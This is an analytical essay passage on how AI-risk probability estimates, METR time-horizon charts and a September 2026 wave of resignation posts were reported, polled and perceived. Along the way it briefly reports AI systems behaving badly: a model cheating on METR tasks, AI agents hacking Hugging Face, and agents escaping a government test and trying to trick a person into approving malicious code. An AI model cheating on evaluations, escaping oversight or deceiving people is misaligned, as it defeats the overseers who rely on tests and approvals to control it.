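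Climate campaigners have had a similar experience with a deadline. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. The Guardian presented this in its headline as 12 years to limit a catastrophe, and some protesters then spoke of 12 years until climate breakdown. Myles Allen, a physicist who worked on the report, objected in The Conversation in 2019 that the report described no cliff edge at 1.5°C and that every half degree mattered. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in Nature Climate Change the same year that the panel itself should challenge the idea of a deadline.

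The climate figure began as a condition for meeting a target, and *AI 2027* began as a forecast of events, but people can mistake either for the date of the disaster. The mistake may be slightly more forgivable with AI, since the scenario does end in disaster if the company keeps racing. The scenario's authors can also be blunter in shorthand than in their forecasts. After the November update, Lifland wrote on X that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months", according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The quoted sentence did not include the condition about a deliberate slowdown.

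### How long a task can AI do?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has no disaster in it at all. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A simplified version of such a curve is

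P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h),

where t is the time that a skilled person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. Suppose that h is ten hours. The model then has a 50% chance on a ten-hour task and a 91% chance on a one-hour task. To get an 80% chance, the task must take no more than two and a half hours, and for a 99% chance, no more than about six minutes. All of these figures describe the same model, but "ten hours" makes a better headline than "six minutes".

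METR has good reasons not to publish the 99% figure. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. A 50% horizon is much easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should leave the model alone with an important job.

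The public mostly sees the trend line, which shows that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold each year. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists take the line as proof that AGI is close, while people who worry about AI safety take it as a sign of the apocalypse. The task lengths are also easy to misunderstand because they are given in the hours a human would need. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish the job in minutes.

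The caveats about the tasks get lost as well. METR's original paper limited its findings to software, but Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, found social media posts that applied them to AI in general. Even a METR staff member, Sydney Von Arx, is quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart itself is partly to blame, because the tasks are contrived and the people who set the human times were a small, biased sample of METR's peers. It attributes the chart's success to a "sheen of rigor", which is close to what critics dislike about p(doom). The comparison is a little unfair to METR, because critics can point to a faulty task or an unusual tester and METR can replace them, while a p(doom) based on a hunch can't be corrected this way.

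A single scoring decision can still change the result greatly. METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR did not regard the results as robust, but a headline writer could truthfully report any of the three figures as METR's measurement.

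METR has since tried to make its tests more realistic. Its newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models kept improving rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

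Results from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below even the lowest figure for Sol, although OpenAI had released a stronger model by then. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI estimated the human times and its staff do messier work than METR's tests. Naam treats the gap as proof that the famous charts mislead. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March, so OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement, from a lower starting point.

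METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast lost its qualifications in press coverage within weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) put the doubling in its headline and left to the body of the article the range of 1.3 to 3, the restriction to well-defined tasks, and the fact that before publication Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. The Business Times kept the point about benchmark tests but left out the range and the missing evidence. It also reported that the AI Futures Project had brought its timeline forward by five months, but that figure was the gap between METR's estimate and the story in *AI 2027*, and the authors' own forecasts had moved by more than that.

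### Ability and danger

Even a perfect measurement of what AI can do would not measure the risk. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, it asked the narrow question of whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research, and stated that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. A system that can do a month's work by itself could be a reliable assistant or a serious threat, depending on its goals, who controls it and what it has access to. Longer time horizons might even reduce some risks if people use the models to find security flaws or improve alignment.

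Ability still matters, because an AI that can't complete a long task without help is unlikely to take over the world. But someone has to decide how much ability would be enough. Kokotajlo once assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In April 2026 he lowered this to one year because a new model had impressed him, though no measurement required the change. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later listed uncertainty about which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would, among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from METR's chart.

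Nora, the invented forecaster, could use the chart for only part of her estimate. She gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If she raised that to 60% because of the chart's rising line, her probability of extinction in that time would go from 10% to 15% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). The two 0.5s, the chance that superintelligence takes over and the chance that a takeover kills everyone, would still be her own guesses.

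## How one estimate spread in September 2026

Nora's figures are guesses, and so was Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", which became world news in September 2026. It came without a chart, survey or chain of steps. Within days, news sites from California to Croatia were covering the estimate or the resignation that had prompted it. By the end of that week, the heads of the largest AI companies were also calling for slower progress, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. The episode is a useful test of what a headline number adds to a warning, but these other events make the number's effect harder to isolate.

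### Two posts

Jacob Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press admit their fear in private. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

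Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, translates all seven posts in the thread, and none of them contains a percentage. The thread gives a deadline, which is a kind of headline number, but Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, and he was describing what other people believe.

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced Coxon's first post and Hubinger's reply, time-stamped 83 minutes apart. Hubinger quoted the post with the deadline and agreed with it, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the next sentence he switched from "we" to "I" and "personally" put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He had spoken for his colleagues about the possibility, but the estimate was his own, and Financial Express told its readers that it was not an official Anthropic forecast.

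He added another qualification in a second post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reprinted in English. He wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than he and his colleagues had expected. Someone who saw only the first post could easily have thought he meant the chatbots people already use.

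Coxon's opening post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* gave 164.8 million later that week. The count then levelled off at 169 million. A software blogger, paddo (2026), gave that figure in *I Agree With Jacob* on 13 September, and Osterhout's copy of the post showed the same total two days later. Hubinger's post had passed 10 million views when GDN Online reported on it, and eventually reached about a quarter of Coxon's total.

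| On about 15 September | Coxon's first post | Hubinger's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in the post | None | More than 10% |
| Views | 169 million | 42.3 million |
| Likes | 791,000 | 58,900 |
| Reposts | 164,000 | 9,760 |
| Replies | 19,900 | 4,860 |
| Reposts per million views | 970 | 231 |
| Replies per million views | 118 | 115 |

People replied to the two posts at almost the same rate, but they were about four times as likely to repost Coxon's. Perhaps a percentage makes people want to argue more than share. But Coxon had just quit his job, while Hubinger still worked for a company that he thought might help to kill everyone, and readers may not have wanted to seem to approve of that by reposting him. Many readers had probably already shared Coxon's thread. The figures can't isolate the effect of the percentage, but they show that the warning without one had the larger audience.

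Most headlines also left out the percentage. Of 31 news headlines about the two posts, nine included it. Thirteen featured Coxon or his resignation instead, as did *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The other nine gave only the claim that AI could kill everyone, sometimes with a deadline. The sample isn't random, and the true share with a percentage is probably lower, because searches that include the figure mostly return headlines that contain it.

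Large outlets did put the number in their headlines, though, including the Los Angeles Times and CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Others gave it only in the text. The headline of *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, mentions a researcher's estimate of the risk but doesn't give the figure.

### How the figure changed in retelling

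Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. Maxwell (2026) reported the minimum as an exact figure in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The article's summary also said that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. His unconditional estimate already accounts for whatever safeguards he expects, so readers who assume that safeguards would lower the risk from 10% may be too optimistic.

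His deadline suffered more. Ten years from the post is September 2036, but paddo's summary, unlike the article beneath it, has "this decade", the same slip that the Los Angeles Times made. The difference is easy to work out if the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years then means a yearly risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%,

which adds up to about 3.4% by the end of 2029. Someone who hears "10% this decade" will therefore think the danger over the next few years is about three times as high as Hubinger's figure implies. If he expects most of the risk to come from later systems, as his second post suggests, the exaggeration is greater still.

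Some outlets were similarly careless with Coxon's deadline and made it later. He had said the end of the decade, but TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* reported it in Turkish as within ten years. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* also paraphrased his warning as being about "the next decade", then quoted his actual words two paragraphs later. Other outlets, including ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) and Dalmacija Danas in the Croatian *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, wrote "by 2030". That is close enough, since people disagree about whether the last year of a decade ends in 9 or 0.

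Journalists seem to have merged the two deadlines. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humanity "this decade", as if they had made one statement. This is partly understandable, because Hubinger quoted the earlier deadline when he called Coxon correct. But he gave his percentage only for the later one.

Some accounts also confused the speakers. L'Express credited the 10% to Coxon, and Briefly's *Shut It Down*, a South African report, called Hubinger a former employee of Anthropic. Both mistakes left the number unchanged but weakened the warning. As the current head of alignment science, Hubinger has more to lose by giving this estimate than someone who has already left, and probably knows more about the company's plans than a colleague who worked on pretraining.

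Axios made the largest change to the estimate itself, in the other direction. In its explainer on how AI might kill everyone, it wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of this within the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion. None of the other accounts changed the 10 to another number, so they repeated the number much more accurately than the words around it.

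### From the resignation to Amodei's essay

Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, researchers at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, who argues that these confirmations made the thread go viral. Marks also said that people close to the technology tend to become more worried as they become more senior, Tom's Guide reported. Paddo also counts as a confirmation an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, that called for "extreme caution", but Pachocki published it on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned.

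Others questioned whether Coxon was qualified to say such things. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making its technology sound powerful, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

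In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalled hearing similar claims from a former OpenAI engineer in 2023. He found the resignation less shocking than the replies from Coxon's colleagues. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* described Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no adequate plan as more alarming than his prediction.

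Much of the discussion was still about the number. Osterhout complained that people had spent the week arguing over the exact odds of extinction, with some preferring 3% and others 50%. This is roughly what Harford feared, but the estimates didn't crowd out everything else, because people also debated publicly and at length that week whether to slow AI down.

On 12 September, Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at property in the countryside. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that when the interviewer asked for a timeline, he gave two years in the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario with swarms of AI agents. These timelines were far shorter than the deadline in his thread, but they were worst cases, not forecasts.

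That same Saturday, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words arguing for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within a couple of hours, and Demis Hassabis also backed the idea. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo points out that Amodei and Coxon agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

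### Was it the number?

Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and his post got 6 million views by paddo's count. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Coxon's post got 28 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was far better known in the field. Fortune (2026) estimated that more senior people had given a version of Coxon's warning at least four times since 2023, and considered Coxon's different because of its reach and the political mood.

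Hubinger's reply is one possible explanation. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. But besides the percentage, his post included his job title, his agreement with a colleague who had just accused their employer of recklessness, and a plain statement that AI could kill all humans. Journalists would still have had a remarkable story without the number. Nobody has published how many views Coxon had gained in the first 83 minutes, so Hubinger may have replied partly because the thread was already spreading quickly.

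The thread's launch was also well prepared. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted the thread, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes of his post, according to paddo. This is ordinary press work and doesn't make the warning less sincere, but it helps explain the early attention and is unrelated to the use of a percentage.

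The Wall Street Journal's explainer, republished by Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, attributes the sudden interest to recent incidents that seemed to bear out the warnings. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, it mentions Anthropic agents that escaped a British government test and tried to trick a real person into approving malicious code. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI down. A reader who had followed any of this would have found Coxon more believable than Leike had seemed two years earlier.

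The best available comparison is the 25% estimate Amodei gave in September 2025. He was more senior than Hubinger, and his number was more than twice as high. The press reported it, but nobody said the subject went mainstream that week, as Vox said of the second week of September 2026. Amodei's wording was vaguer than Hubinger's, but his case suggests that a high percentage from a prominent insider isn't enough to cause public alarm.

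Most plausibly, the hacks had made people ready to listen, Coxon's resignation gave them a story, and Hubinger's agreement made it hard to dismiss. The number probably helped at the last stage, because "more than 10%" fits in a headline and is more striking than "a senior colleague agrees". How much it helped is unknown. A cleaner test would need two similar insiders to issue the same warning in the same week, one with a percentage and one without.

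### What the polls found

The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Politico, as quoted by Common Dreams, shortened this to 63% saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day". This changes the meaning slightly, because people who see only a small risk also think it could happen.

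| Pollster and dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Same | 2,064 | Whether to pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
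| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 | Whether slowing AI development is good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Same | 1,277 | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |

SmarterArticles compares the 53% with the 63% and concludes that belief in the danger "rose on cue". The ten-point gap is too large to be sampling error, which would account for about three points. But YouGov asked about likelihood, while Public First asked about risk. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's minimum could reasonably call a 10% chance of extinction a significant risk and still consider extinction unlikely. Public First would count that person in its 63%, but YouGov would not count them in its 53%, even if their view stayed the same. The rise could be real, or the wording could explain all of it.

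Reuters/Ipsos avoided this problem by repeating a question. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which carried the Reuters report, this was the highest share since the series began in March. The report gives the size of the September sample but not the August one. If both had 1,277 people, the standard error of the change is

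√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 3.8 points, so a rise of three points could easily be due to chance. Ipsos would have needed about 4,800 people in August for the rise to exceed the margin, and more after allowing for the weighting that pollsters apply to online samples. Opinion may still have risen, since the same figures are also consistent with a rise of six points. People can also think that AI harms society because of jobs or data centres, without having heard of Hubinger.

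All the September polls found more support for slowing AI than for carrying on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The wording matters too, because "slow down" is a milder proposal than "pause" and got a higher share in the Reuters/Ipsos poll than "pause" did in Politico's. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that both Trump voters (44% to 40%) and Harris voters (58% to 28%) favoured a pause over continued development.

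None of this shows what effect the 10% estimate had. By the time Public First began its survey, the public had heard from Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman, Musk and President Trump. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but the published results don't show how many had heard Hubinger's number. Concern had also been growing before anyone read either post. SmarterArticles cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the middle of 2026.

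### What politicians did

Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell" on 10 September. He then rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause, and said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. The warning got his attention but didn't change the policy he preferred.

On 11 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction. He said he had none, except that America might fail to "win AI". Within days he was calling such fears a hoax. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, criticised him for this and asked Congress to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. On 15 September Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, appeared together at a Washington forum to demand tighter control of AI. The alliance was unusual, but both men had criticised the industry before September.

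Most of the legislation that people connected with that week's events was also already under way. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and formally presented it on the 23rd. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in the week of the posts. According to the Los Angeles Times, one creates a framework for independent organisations to check whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Such bills take months to pass, so a viral thread can't have prompted them, though it may have made them easier to sign.

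The Wall Street Journal found that none of the bills in Congress on rogue AI had made much progress, including one from Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu that would require "kill switches" in powerful models. Reuters wrote later in September that little federal action had followed the calls for it, and that action was unlikely soon because the House was in recess until November. The British government first responded by telling CBS News that it would continue to test the most advanced models.

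The companies moved faster than Congress. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators watch its work, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coxon's thread may well have hastened Amodei's essay, which appeared four days later. But Amodei opened the essay with the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building AI, which would both have been reasons to act even if Hubinger had never posted a percentage.

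There is less evidence that ordinary people acted. SmarterArticles argues that nothing happened. Its most exact measure is a London protest that drew about 300 marchers, but that took place on 28 February, more than six months before the posts, so it can't show how anybody responded to them. It does show how small the organised movement was when the warning came, so a frightened reader in September would have had few local groups to join.

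The news coverage outlasted the surge of views, which was nearly over by 13 September. SmarterArticles discussed the 10% in mid-October, and L'Express repeated it in December. Two articles are weak evidence that the wider public was still paying attention. The simplest check would be for Public First to ask a new sample its September question in exactly the same words.

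## What audiences take from a probability

Nobody can observe how September 2026 would have gone without the percentage in Hubinger's post, but psychologists can make similar comparisons on a small scale. They randomly assign people to read versions of a short text that differ by one phrase, then compare their answers. Most of this research is about climate change, disease or unemployment, but it is relevant to AI because a reader of "more than 10%" also has to work out what the speaker means, whether to trust the figure and how much to worry.

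### Words and numbers

The United Nations climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed sentences from its reports to more than 11,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Fordham University, where Budescu worked, reports that the great majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Readers generally took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel meant. Printing numbers beside the words improved understanding in every country and doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme phrases as intended.

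Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from American intelligence reports. One group saw only the phrase, and another also saw its official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Readers gave the lowest and highest probabilities that they thought the authors meant. The researchers then calculated

overlap = points shared by the two ranges ÷ points covered by either.

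If the official range is 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points out of the 19 they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only words and 66% when they also saw the official range in brackets. A third group could click on a table of official meanings, but fewer than half did, and the group's average overlap was only 39%.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) added a version that gave the probability only in numbers. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive.

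| Study | Measure | Words only | Words and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | Overlap with the intended range | 32% | 66% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | Best guess inside the intended range | 59% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | Best guess inside the intended range | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Words added nothing for readers who already had the numbers. Of those who saw only words, 37% gave an answer of roughly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. As a result, the typical answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same.

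These experiments favor numerical formats, since someone who has just read "60–90%" can repeat it. Even so, nearly a third of the readers who saw numbers gave a best guess outside the range. The experiments also used events that readers could picture, whereas people who hear a p(doom) may disagree about which event it refers to.

Describing a probability in words can also imply advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its success was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given both phrases the same probability. Organisations also define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the climate panel and 60–90% to NATO. An AI researcher who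 replaces a percentage with "a small but serious chance" would lose a good deal of clarity.

### Ranges and trust

Nora, the invented forecaster, could give a range instead of saying 10%, but she might fear that people would trust her less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in four experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one version, participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

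The researchers expressed the results as effect sizes:

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. To see what this means, imagine picking one person who read the plain number and one who read another version. If the versions made no difference, the first person would report more trust in 50% of such pairs. If the answers follow bell curves, an effect of 0.15 raises this to 54%, and an effect of 0.55 raises it to 65%. Trust in the people behind the number fell by only 0.03 with a range and by 0.21 with the sentence.

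The team repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed that the number was less certain, but they did not report measurably less trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague admission of uncertainty instead lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, some of the 2,309 British participants read a forecast of the next week's deaths, which is a little closer to a p(doom) than a current statistic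 is. The range caused no measurable loss of trust in that study, in the number or in the people who produced it. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists, so the question isn't settled for forecasts.

A small average effect can also hide opposite reactions. Branden Johnson and the risk-perception psychologist Paul Slovic ran some of the first experiments with ranges, which were about environmental health. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants in these and later studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and another 8–20% as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

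These results suggest that Nora should still state her best guess when she gives a range. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a range alone lowered trust in the number by at least 0.35, but a range printed beside a central figure had no clear effect. "About 10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%" may be safer than "somewhere between 1% and 50%". Readers judged the number equally certain with or without the word "estimated", so very light hedges seem to have no effect. Hubinger's "I personally think" may have gone unnoticed too.

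The top of Nora's range is 50 times the bottom, though, compared with about 13 times for the widest range in the experiments. The experiments also used official statistics, which come from a known method. Readers would learn from her range that she can't say whether the danger is slight or as likely as a coin toss. If they then trusted her number less, they would arguably be right.

### "1 in 10" and "10%"

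Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor found in 2000 that even professionals react differently to the same risk when it is given as a frequency instead of a percentage. They asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. 41% refused when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent. Slovic's explanation is that "20 of every 100" makes people imagine actual violent patients.

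In a more recent study, *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024) told 534 residents of Trento, Italy, how much the immigrant share of the population had grown in ten years. Of those who read that it had gone from 1 in 40 to 1 in 15, 76.5% called the increase high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read that it had gone from 2.5% to 6.6%. The researchers chose to combine "high" and "very high" because that gave the largest effect, but the groups also differed on "very high" alone, which 33% of the first group and 19% of the second chose.

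The Trento experiment is weak evidence about a single figure such as "1 in 10", because it presented a change in probability. The number after "1 in" fell by 25, while the percentage rose by about four points, so anyone who looked only at the digits would see a larger change in the "1 in" version. Dickson and colleagues also mention an Italian study that found no effect and a review suggesting that the effect is weaker than researchers first believed. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, three of 14 people said that frequencies made a risk seem higher, but seven found them hard to understand.

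Slovic's explanation may not apply to extinction. Anyone can imagine 20 violent patients out of 100, but a "1 in 10" chance of extinction would have to refer to ten worlds. A hurried reader might think it means that one person in ten will die. When the COVID-19 researchers told people that 75% of the population had a higher risk than they did, three of eight made a similar mistake and thought their own risk was 75%.

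### When the outcome is dreadful

Some people may hardly react to the size of a probability at all. In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about "probability neglect", the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. One of his main examples was an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

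| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance rose 99-fold, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Sunstein concluded that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued instead that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no obvious price to multiply, so they respond less to its probability whether or not they dread it.

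Both explanations would apply to extinction, which is dreadful and has no price. If the public reacts to it as the students reacted to the shock, a p(doom) of 25% will worry people only slightly more than one of 5%. That might partly explain why Amodei's 25% caused less alarm in 2025 than Hubinger's lower figure did a year later, though the two cases differed in many other ways. It would also mean advocates gain little from a higher estimate, and a careful reduction from 10% to 2% would reassure hardly anyone. But paying to avoid a shock is very different from judging a forecast of everyone's death, and the students' answers can't show how far the comparison holds.

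### Does a percentage sound expert?

Gold and Valentine both fear that listeners will mistake a researcher's percentage for the result of an established method. The psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested a similar idea in 2014 and found that people took precise estimates as a sign that the person giving them was confident. Confidence is not quite the same as expertise, but the finding suggests that a precise p(doom) such as 11.3% would mislead people more than a round figure such as "more than 10%".

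Intelligence analysts have had the same fear as Gold. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit that added numbers to its verbal forecasts between 2004 and 2011. Its members at first resisted using numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think the figures were scientific measurements. They later got used to the numbers, and the head of the unit reported that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgements. That is one manager's account, and it doesn't show where readers thought the numbers came from. Researchers could test this by showing people a statement about AI containing either "10%" or "a serious chance" and asking whether they thought the estimate came from data, a model or the speaker's own judgement.

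### An evening at Harvard

A full test for AI would not be hard to run. One group would read Hubinger's post as he wrote it, a second would read it without the percentage, and others would read it with 1% or 50% in place of 10%. Another group could read the post attributed to someone outside the industry. About 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.15 standard deviations. There does not seem to be a published experiment on AI risk that isolates the number this way, although a small or recent one could easily have escaped notice.

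*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measures how people respond to a warning about AI. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50% to 70%, and the share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

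Both changes are smaller than they sound. Respondents chose from bands such as 40–60%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring bands. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band. The rise from 93% to 96% amounts to two people, although the share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The event affected newcomers most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. The hour of argument probably persuaded some of them, but the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when a few people may have judged it differently than they would have before.

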